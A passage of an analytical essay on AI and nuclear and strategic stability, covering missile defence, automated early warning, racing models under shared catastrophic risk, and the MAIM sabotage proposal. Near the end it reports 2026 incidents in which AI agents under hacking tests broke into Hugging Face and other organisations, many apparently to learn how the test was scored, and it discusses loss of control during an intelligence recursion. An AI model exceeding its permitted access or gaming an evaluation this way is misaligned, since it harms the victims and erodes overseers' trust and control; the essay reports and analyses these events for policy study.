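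| 90 per cent | 90 per cent of the rest | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | None | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent of the rest | 0.3 | 74 per cent |

A missile defence that stops nine warheads in ten helps the attacker as much as raising the success of its first strike from 90 to 99 per cent. Even if both the strike and the defence worked extremely well, the attacker would still have about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. The real odds could be quite different, because warheads share submarines and missiles and so tend to survive or be destroyed together.

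Stopping nine in ten would be very difficult. Interceptors that hit warheads in mid-flight, as the existing American ones do, can't easily distinguish them from decoys, and a decoy balloon is much cheaper than an interceptor. Space-based interceptors avoid this problem by hitting the missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning and before it releases warheads or decoys. But interceptors in low orbit are constantly moving around the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to reach the missile in time.

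*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number of interceptors needed to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 at more than 1,600, and much higher for a missile with faster engines. Pimpale imagines a system with tens of thousands of interceptors. If the requirement rises in proportion to the number of missiles, 40,000 interceptors could deal with about 25 Hwasong-18s fired together from one area. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a very effective first strike, but China could respond by putting more missiles in one place.

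China would also have time to respond. The Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome would take three years, which the essay calls generous, and nobody can launch tens of thousands of satellites in secret. China could add missiles or turn to weapons that a missile shield doesn't cover, such as nuclear torpedoes aimed at coastal cities, stealth bombers or bombs smuggled in beforehand. Some of these would be harder to control than missiles, so an effective shield could leave the United States facing a more dangerous deterrent.

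### Would a large AI lead change this?

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today. He lists six things an attacker must do together: prevent the victim from launching on warning, find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop the surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo on nuclear use. He thinks very accurate, low-yield weapons could help overcome the taboo by reducing deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But he thinks deterrence has held because such a strike is too expensive, rather than because it is physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment to about a tenth of what it is now. A country with a large lead could then afford all the satellites, drones and interceptors it would need for a strike at once.

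His argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million each, the defence would win.

That is a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The example also uses only one interceptor per missile. If a space-based system needs 1,600 per missile, they would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, which helps the defender, so the true cost ratio could favour either side. But the example doesn't show that AI would reverse that ratio.

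Even the tenfold fall in costs would require more than automating research and office work. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by some 70 to 80 per cent.

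Pimpale partly answers this with the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. A star tracker can cost more than $100,000 but contain parts worth perhaps a few thousand. Much of the price covers design and testing, which manufacturers could in principle automate. Military equipment requires even more paperwork. A large fall in costs is therefore possible, though a tenfold fall across a whole arsenal is a bold forecast.

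The lagging country can also respond, sometimes without advanced AI. Inflatable launchers and noisy underwater decoys are already cheap. Pimpale thinks that building more silos would work at first, but that they would eventually cost the lagging country more to build than they cost the leader to defeat. He says a treaty limiting satellites and interceptors would favor the lagging country, so the leader would have little reason to sign it. He also discusses interfering with the leader's AI projects, which has its own problems.

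Winter-Levy and Lalwani disagree with Pimpale mostly about timing. They expect rivals to counter each advance before it becomes decisive, as happened with submarines during the Cold War. Lalwani concedes that a *fast takeoff*, in which AI improves so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous before rivals can react, "could really change the calculus". Pimpale's warning also depends on a large lead. If the lead stays small or grows slowly, all three would probably agree that deterrence survives.

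China is unlikely to fall that far behind. It has its own AI industry, so Chinese engineers could probably automate whatever American engineers could, though some time later. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore concludes that even a clear American victory in the AI race would probably not disarm China. Its outlook for Russia is much worse because Russia, despite having many more warheads than China, has almost no ability to compete in AI.

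Interceptors and satellite constellations take years to build and everyone can see them, so I worry more about software. A program that suddenly made sense of data from existing sensors could expose submarines without their owners knowing. Until the owners found out, they would have no reason to change their patrols, so the usual reply that the defender will adapt would not apply. The attacker would still have to deal with missiles in silos and on trucks, and with its own doubts about the program.

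### Less confidence, more automation

A country can become dangerous merely by thinking it might lose its ability to retaliate. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that states with less confidence in their retaliatory forces are more likely to automate those forces in risky ways. A government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait for its officers to check an alarm, but one that expects to lose everything in ten minutes may want software to check it, or even to fire the missiles.

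The Soviet Union moved partway in this direction during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most of them, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Goldstein and Salib fear that AI could make such "dead hand" systems popular again, perhaps in versions that launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop them.

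The other temptation is to use AI for early warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was false. An AI system would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are no recordings of real ones, and it might fail in ways its designers had never simulated. If the military trusted the system enough to remove the officer, nobody would be there to overrule it. An officer who stayed might trust it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

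Horowitz doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, because armed forces want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. Better software could also recognise a real launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. He expects the greatest danger early on, while people believe AI works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little, and their confidence will match its performance only with experience. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it.

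On this argument, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have the strongest motive to automate, because their forces are the most exposed. The argument also gives a reason to be less alarmed by China's build-up, since Beijing has less need for a dead hand if more missiles make it confident that some would survive. Golden Dome could increase that need, even if it never works. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but their statement doesn't settle how far officers may rely on software to judge what is happening.

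A recent incident gives some idea of what relying on AI can look like. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept in September 2026, said that an AI error could have led to human extinction. The article relies on CNN's report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which supports a narrower claim. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military prepared to intercept the ship.

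The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and got no comment from the Pentagon.

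One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but getting from a boarding party to a nuclear exchange would have taken many more decisions in both capitals. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran and held it up for weeks until an inspection found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The 2026 incident mainly illustrates automation bias, since a false claim got as far as an armed operation before anyone checked it properly. An officer reading a map of supposed submarine positions could make the same mistake.

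### What second place would cost

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, ask what a country would gain by being the first to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). They use OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Many people in the AI industry expect the first country to build it to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligent AI could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

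If he is right, the losing country would be at the winner's mercy. Goldstein and Salib think he might be, but they point out that if he is wrong, the winner could have the world's best economy and conventional forces and still be unable to invade or dictate terms to a country that could destroy its cities in reply. Winter-Levy gives the present-day example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has little power to force Russia to give up anything it cares about enough.

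A surviving arsenal best protects a country against the demands that would harm it most. If a general war would mean a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier examples, a country facing a demand that would mean a loss of 500, such as accepting foreign control of its government, would rather run any risk of war below 50 per cent than give in. The arsenal therefore protects a country's territory and government far better than its influence abroad.

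The United States could lose much of that influence if it came second. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so China could probably expand there if it had far better conventional weapons. The leader might also fight more proxy wars, because it would expect to win them. They write that the United States would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory.

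If China came second in the AI race, its position would be somewhat different because of Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of its territory. An American government with a large AI lead might be tempted to support the island's formal independence, but China's nuclear threats would be easiest to believe over this kind of issue. The United States would have to guess how much risk Chinese leaders would take, and better AI might not make the guess much safer.

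*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises a good objection to this reassuring view. The leading country could make many small demands, none large enough to justify nuclear war, while its economy pulled further ahead. It might also use AI-written propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was pointless. The Soviet Union collapsed despite having thousands of nuclear weapons.

The Soviet case only partly supports the objection. Nobody occupied Russia or took away its arsenal, and within a generation it was invading its neighbours. Propaganda might also work less well on leaders with their own AI advisers. But the Communist Party did lose power. The Chinese party has studied that collapse for decades as a warning, and its leaders might see little difference between being outgrown and being conquered.

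How the two governments should run the AI race still depends heavily on whether the loser's nuclear forces would survive. A government that expects the loser to be conquered has reason to take almost any risk to avoid losing, including skipping safety tests or attacking its rival before the rival finishes. A government that expects its submarines and launchers to survive can accept building AGI a year or two later. Each government therefore has an interest in the other being confident that its forces will survive, as well as in being confident itself. An American official who wants China to be careful with AI would do better not to tell Beijing that the winner will be able to disarm the loser, particularly since that is probably untrue.

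## Whether a shared risk of losing control of AI restrains rivals

A country that comes second in AI can still protect itself from the winner if its nuclear missiles would survive an attack, but those missiles would not protect it from an AI system that nobody controls. If the United States or China built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the system could ruin both countries. This shared danger resembles mutual vulnerability, and one might hope that fear of it would restrain both.

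A shared risk of losing control of AI doesn't necessarily restrain rivals, because two countries can know they share a danger without either slowing down. Supporters of racing often deny that there is any restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one who also denies that the danger is shared: "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." That is wrong if the winner can't control what it has built.

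### How the catastrophe cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two countries racing to deploy AGI. As a simple example, suppose the race ends when one country deploys. That country gains 100 if its system is safe, and the other gains nothing. Whichever country deploys, there is a probability q that the system causes a catastrophe worth −1,000 to each country.

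Suppose also that China will deploy tomorrow whatever the United States does. If the United States deploys today, its expected payoff is 100(1−q) − 1,000q. If it holds back, its expected payoff is −1,000q, because the Chinese system would be just as dangerous. Deploying first is therefore better by 100(1−q). With q at 20 per cent, the choice is between −120 and −200. Both are terrible, but a president with only these options will deploy first. Valuing the catastrophe at −1 million instead of −1,000 would make both options worse by the same amount, so deploying first would still be better by 80.

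The answer is very different if China will wait as long as the United States does. Holding back is then worth 0, and deploying is better only if 100(1−q) is greater than 1,000q, which requires q to be below about 9 per cent. At 20 per cent, a president who deployed would accept an expected loss of 120.

Tan's full model adds a cost of deploying, I, and lets the second country receive a share of the prize, S. If V is the prize, D the damage from a catastrophe and π the chance that the system is safe, the two payoffs are:

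- for the country that deploys first, (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I;
- for the other country, SπV − (1−π)D.

The expected damage, (1−π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A country does better by leading than by following once the prize exceeds I/((1−2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D. But leading has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds (I + (1−π)D)/((1−S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, where each country rushes to deploy even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

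Here are the values when deploying costs 10, the second country gets nothing, and the system has a 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe.

| Prize needed for | Catastrophe of −1,000 | Catastrophe of −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading to be better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Leading to be better than nobody deploying | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |
| Deployment to benefit the two countries taken together | 512.5 | 5,012.5 |

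A prize of 100 is inside the suicide region in both columns. Making the catastrophe ten times worse enlarges the region, because it raises the prize needed to justify the risk but not the prize needed to start the race.

Fear of losing control of AI can even make a country race faster. Suppose Washington thinks that an American system would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one 20 per cent. Leading is then worth −10 and following −200, ignoring the cost of deploying. The gap is 190, and 100 of it comes from the belief that the American system would be safer. Tan calls this part the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. He gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued that his firm needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Chinese leaders could reason in the same way about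 American companies, and each side would then race because it thought the other's system was more dangerous.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In a nuclear standoff, holding back avoids the disaster, so the greater the expected retaliation, the stronger the reason not to strike first. Tan concludes that the logic of mutual assured destruction does not apply to AI.

The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, because he compares a nuclear rival that waits with an AI rival that doesn't. Nuclear restraint also weakens when a leader thinks the enemy is about to attack, as McNamara's 1965 estimates showed. If an AI rival would wait, fear of an uncontrolled system should deter as well as fear of retaliation does. It might deter better, since nobody would have to decide to carry out the threat.

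The more important difference is what happens to a country that waits and wrongly trusts its rival to wait too. In a nuclear rivalry, a country with a second-strike capability can still retaliate after an attack. A country that delays deploying AI for fear of losing control has no comparable protection. If its rival deploys, it either suffers the catastrophe anyway or faces a country with a working superintelligence.

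### When restraint can be stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One of them will build AGI either way. If either accelerates, both incur a shared penalty that represents the extra risk.

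Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 0, and a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 30. If accelerating also adds more than 30 to each country's expected loss from a shared catastrophe, it is a mistake, and neither country has a reason to abandon the careful pace. If the catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each country, that takes an increase of only a little over three percentage points in the probability of catastrophe.

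But the shared cost cancels in this model too if the other country is already accelerating, because the extra danger then exists whatever one does. Joining in raises one's chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent without adding to the danger, so mutual acceleration is stable however large the shared cost is. If the shared cost is above 30, mutual restraint is also stable and both countries prefer it, but each needs to be confident that the other will choose it. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If the shared cost is below 30, only mutual acceleration is stable, as in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

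Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which the countries earn something from AI in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 20, so that accelerating against a careful rival brings a net gain of 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the careful pace needs to earn only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to earn 10 more. Companies that release better models sooner usually earn more before AGI arrives, so this condition could be hard to meet, and it gets harder as AGI comes closer. Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a newer RAND paper, adds existential risk that accumulates on the way to AGI and finds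 that this could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues study a choice made before the race begins, whereas the countries in his model are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Both models therefore imply the same choice for a country whose rival is certain to race, but they differ on whether a country should treat that as certain.

Real leaders would usually be somewhere in between. In the example with a prize of 100 and no cost of deploying, we can work out how likely a rival's deployment must be for going first to be the better choice.

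| Risk that deployment causes a catastrophe | Go first if the rival's chance of deploying is above (catastrophe of −1,000) | Go first if the rival's chance of deploying is above (catastrophe of −10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Any chance, even zero | 81 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |

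The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal in this table. It stops mattering only when the rival is certain to deploy, which is the case Tan analyses. A government that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival deploying and a 20 per cent risk of disaster should wait.

The table assumes that coming second leaves a country no worse off than it is today. If coming second meant subjugation, with a loss of 500 even when the winner's system was safe, the 60 per cent in the third row would fall to 20 per cent. A surviving nuclear arsenal makes subjugation less likely, so nuclear mutual vulnerability could make restraint in AI easier.

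### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the choice a *trust dilemma*, another name for a coordination game of this kind. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual reason for racing, which is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They then try to show that this same premise is a reason not to race.

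A system that could defeat every other military would be the worst one to lose control of. Its abilities would also have to improve extremely quickly to give one country such a lead before the others could respond, leaving little time to find ways of controlling it. So anyone who expects an enormous military advantage should also expect a high risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack the project before it was finished, and that the few people in charge of a successful American system could use it against American democracy.

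They argue that a country doesn't need to be sure its rival is complying with an agreement, because mutual restraint would be so much better than a race. The table above supports this. At a 20 per cent risk and with a catastrophe valued at −10,000, an inspection system could make waiting the better choice even if it left considerable doubt about the rival's compliance.

In one of their own examples, the shared risk may not restrain the United States. It thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and that China will then either lose control or dominate the United States. If American leaders regard loss of control and Chinese domination as equally bad, they face a 10 per cent risk if they build and a 20 per cent risk if they don't, so they build. To change that decision,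 inspections would have to convince them that China's chance of building one was below 10 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman think inspections could do this, since a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They also suggest outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. Arms control often fails because inspectors who learn enough to confirm compliance also learn military secrets, but they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the leading companies sell their most capable general-purpose models to ordinary customers. An inspector might have to judge whether the next version of a commercial product would be too capable. Better algorithms could also make large data centres unnecessary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who want to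 avoid a race, accept in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this is likely in the long run.

Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), had earlier addressed the assumption behind Tan's result in *Against racing to AGI*. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. If China would race only because the United States was racing, Washington could not take Chinese deployment as given.

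### What a country gains by waiting

Tan assumes that safety research makes a system safer over time. Yet he compares leading with following at the same deployment date, so the risk of catastrophe is the same for both and cancels out. If holding back delays the first deployment, that deployment should carry less risk, and the risk no longer cancels out of the comparison.

Suppose China is certain to deploy in a year, and the risk today is 20 per cent. Deploying now is worth −120 to the United States. If a year of research cuts the risk to 10 per cent, letting China go first is worth −100, so the United States should wait even though it will lose the race. If research cuts the risk only to 15 per cent, waiting is worth −150, so deploying now is better. A larger catastrophe would justify waiting for a smaller reduction in risk. If the catastrophe were valued at −10,000, a fall from 20 to 19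 per cent would be enough.

However, the United States could also wait until the day before China is ready, when the risk would be almost the same as on China's date. China could then plan to deploy a day before that, and the United States a day earlier still. If each knows the other's plans and can deploy immediately, they may keep choosing earlier dates until they are back in Tan's race.

Uncertainty about the rival's timing makes this less likely. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China will deploy in the next month, and that a month of research would cut the risk from 20 to 19 per cent. Deploying now is still worth −120. Waiting a month and then deploying, unless China has deployed first, is worth about −113. The slightly safer system outweighs the small chance of losing the prize, and the advantage of waiting grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

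All this depends on safety research making progress while countries wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a contrary argument for racing. Safety researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. If that is right, a country that waits gives up part of its chance at the prize for little benefit. The argument is weaker for a country that already has a capable system it doesn't fully understand, since its researchers can study that one before anyone builds the next.

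Tan accepts that the leading country might slow down if monitoring confirmed that its rival was far behind. But he thinks monitoring could increase the danger near the end of the race, because a country that learned its rival was about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system. He would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the earlier example, with a catastrophe valued at −1,000 and a deployment cost of 10, the second country would need about 49 per cent of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. It would also have to believe that the winner would keep its promise to share after becoming much stronger.

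### Whether leaders believe in the danger

In these models, both countries have the same estimate of the risk. Suppose American leaders put it at 20 per cent but Chinese leaders put it at 2 per cent. China would deploy even if it were sure that the United States would wait, because 2 per cent is below the 9 per cent threshold. American leaders who understood this would have no reason to wait either. A shared risk of catastrophe therefore restrains two rivals only if both believe the risk is high enough and each knows that the other does.

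President Trump has given Beijing little reason to think that he is frightened of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report from September 2026 in which he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, September 2026) reports that he said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord relies on the companies to police themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026).

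A president could say all this and still be worried in private, since he also wants to impress investors and voters. But if Chinese leaders conclude from this that he will deploy regardless of what they do, they are in Tan's version of the race, even if he would have waited.

Chinese officials have generally sounded more cautious. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from Americans, including technology companies that want to avoid regulation. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it has allowed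 sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China.

That is evidence against a race but only weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. They might be holding back because they doubt that superintelligence is possible soon, or because they want to spend the money on robots and factories. Rendall and colleagues themselves suspect that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. A government that holds back because of such doubts could start racing as soon as it changed its mind about what AI can do.

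After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

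The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network and Washington wanted to explain this before Beijing treated it as an attack. It does not limit what either country builds or let either check what the other is training, so it does little to create the trust that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. The two governments evidently think some AI dangers are worth discussing, but a government can want to talk about accidents and criminals without believing that it might lose control of its own systems.

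### The incidents of 2026

Tan predicts that a *warning shot*, a serious but survivable AI disaster, will not slow the race unless it leads to new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for unsafe deployment or sharing of the prize. Many people expect such a disaster to frighten governments into cooperating. Leaders may learn from it that the catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the size of the catastrophe cancels out when they compare racing with holding back. In the basic example, even if leaders raised their estimate of the risk from 20 to 50 per cent, the advantage of going first would fall only from 80 to 50.

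There is more reason for hope if the rivalry is a coordination game. After a public accident, each government learns of the danger and knows that the other has seen it too. If that makes each more confident that the other will wait, both may move from racing to restraint without any new law.

The accidents of 2026 were small but alarming. In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic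 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved a model planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

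These companies paused despite fierce competition, so Tan's prediction is wrong if it means that accidents make no difference to anyone in a race.

But the company responsible bore much of the loss from these accidents. OpenAI faced a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, Axios, September 2026) and had to consider its customers and possible lawsuits, while its competitors did not have to bear the consequences of its mistake. In Tan's model, a private loss of this kind does not cancel, which is why he recommends liability. The pauses may be evidence that companies fear being blamed, but little evidence that they fear a catastrophe that would also hit everyone else.

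The early pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. A company can lose two weeks in 2026 without losing the race for good. A pause would be much more impressive if the company believed it was two weeks from AGI and its rival was three weeks away.

The company leaders' requests fit the coordination game better. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Both men seem to want a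 slower race, but the step each was willing to take alone does not require his company to slow down.

Tan's model is about countries, and his prediction has done better for them so far. Trump responded with a voluntary accord and a promise not to slow down. It is too early to say that the warning has failed, because the talks with China might eventually lead to limits and less than three months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Tan's prediction would be seriously weakened if a government that believed it was ahead gave up part of its lead after an accident. As of early October 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has announced such a concession.

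## Whether the threat of sabotage can do the work of retaliation

In Tan's model, a country whose rival is certain to deploy can only go first or follow. A real government could also try to sabotage the rival's system before it works. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence based on this option and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a government will not bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage any such attempt.

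### Why a rival might attack a data centre

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other governments' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. If the rival kept control, it could design weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that cancel out nuclear deterrence. If it lost control, the system would endanger everyone. Promises wouldn't reassure the other governments. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes.

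They most fear an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A country only months ahead might use a huge fleet of automated researchers to turn its lead into an enormous one. Humans would also have less oversight of AI during a recursion than at any earlier stage, so it is a likely way to lose control.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could interrupt such a project. It would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies protect their secrets badly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

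Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It starts with spying and covert interference, continues through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and ends with threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that escalates slowly gives its rival several chances to stop.

They don't expect this arrangement to stay stable without work. They want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers.

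The strangest request in the MAIM proposal is that governments should not harden their AI projects too much against sabotage. There is a nuclear precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defences, which left both countries' cities exposed. But each country went on protecting its missiles and submarines. Under MAIM, a government would have to leave its AI projects exposed even though it expected them to make it powerful.

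### Retaliation and pre-emption

| | Nuclear deterrence under mutual vulnerability | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response? | A nuclear attack | A project that looks likely to produce a dominant AI |
| Can the other side see the trigger? | Yes, at the latest when the warheads explode | Partly, through spying, satellites or inspections |
| Does the ability to respond survive? | Yes, by definition | Probably until the project succeeds, and perhaps not afterwards |
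| What does the response achieve? | It devastates the attacker, too late to save the victim | It delays the project and might stop it |
| Does it punish an act or prevent one? | It punishes | It prevents |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, including whether an attack on an AI project would succeed.

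Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, whereas under MAIM a government acts before its rival finishes its project, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need to identify an attacker or have a force that can survive an attack. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often fit reality poorly.

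They are right about the logic, but their answer removes most of the reassurance suggested by MAIM's name, which is modeled on MAD. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to strike first and escape retaliation, while MAIM makes a kind of first strike the policy.

The difference matters most when a government has to decide quickly. A president with missile submarines at sea has time to check a report of an attack, but a government that suspects its rival is about to finish a superintelligence may not have time to check that suspicion. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to prevent the attack, so a would-be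 saboteur has to act before a deadline it doesn't know. Some Americans saw a similar deadline in the late 1940s and wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

Prevention also has to work far more reliably than punishment. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that builds it, and the project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds, the country loses the 10 it spent, so trying is still worthwhile unless its rivals have more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Now suppose its rivals can't stop the project but might respond with a nuclear attack that does 1,000 in damage. The project would then be a mistake if the chance of that attack were more than 9 per cent.

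Rehman and colleagues make the same objection in words. They argue that a country that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage happened, so it might as well go ahead with the programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to try, because that country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. In the example, if protection raised the cost from 10 to 40, a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project would be enough to deter. That is an improvement, but still far above 9 per cent. Their reply is also in tension with their advice against hardening, because the protection that raises the cost also makes sabotage less likely to succeed.

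### Would sabotage stop anything?

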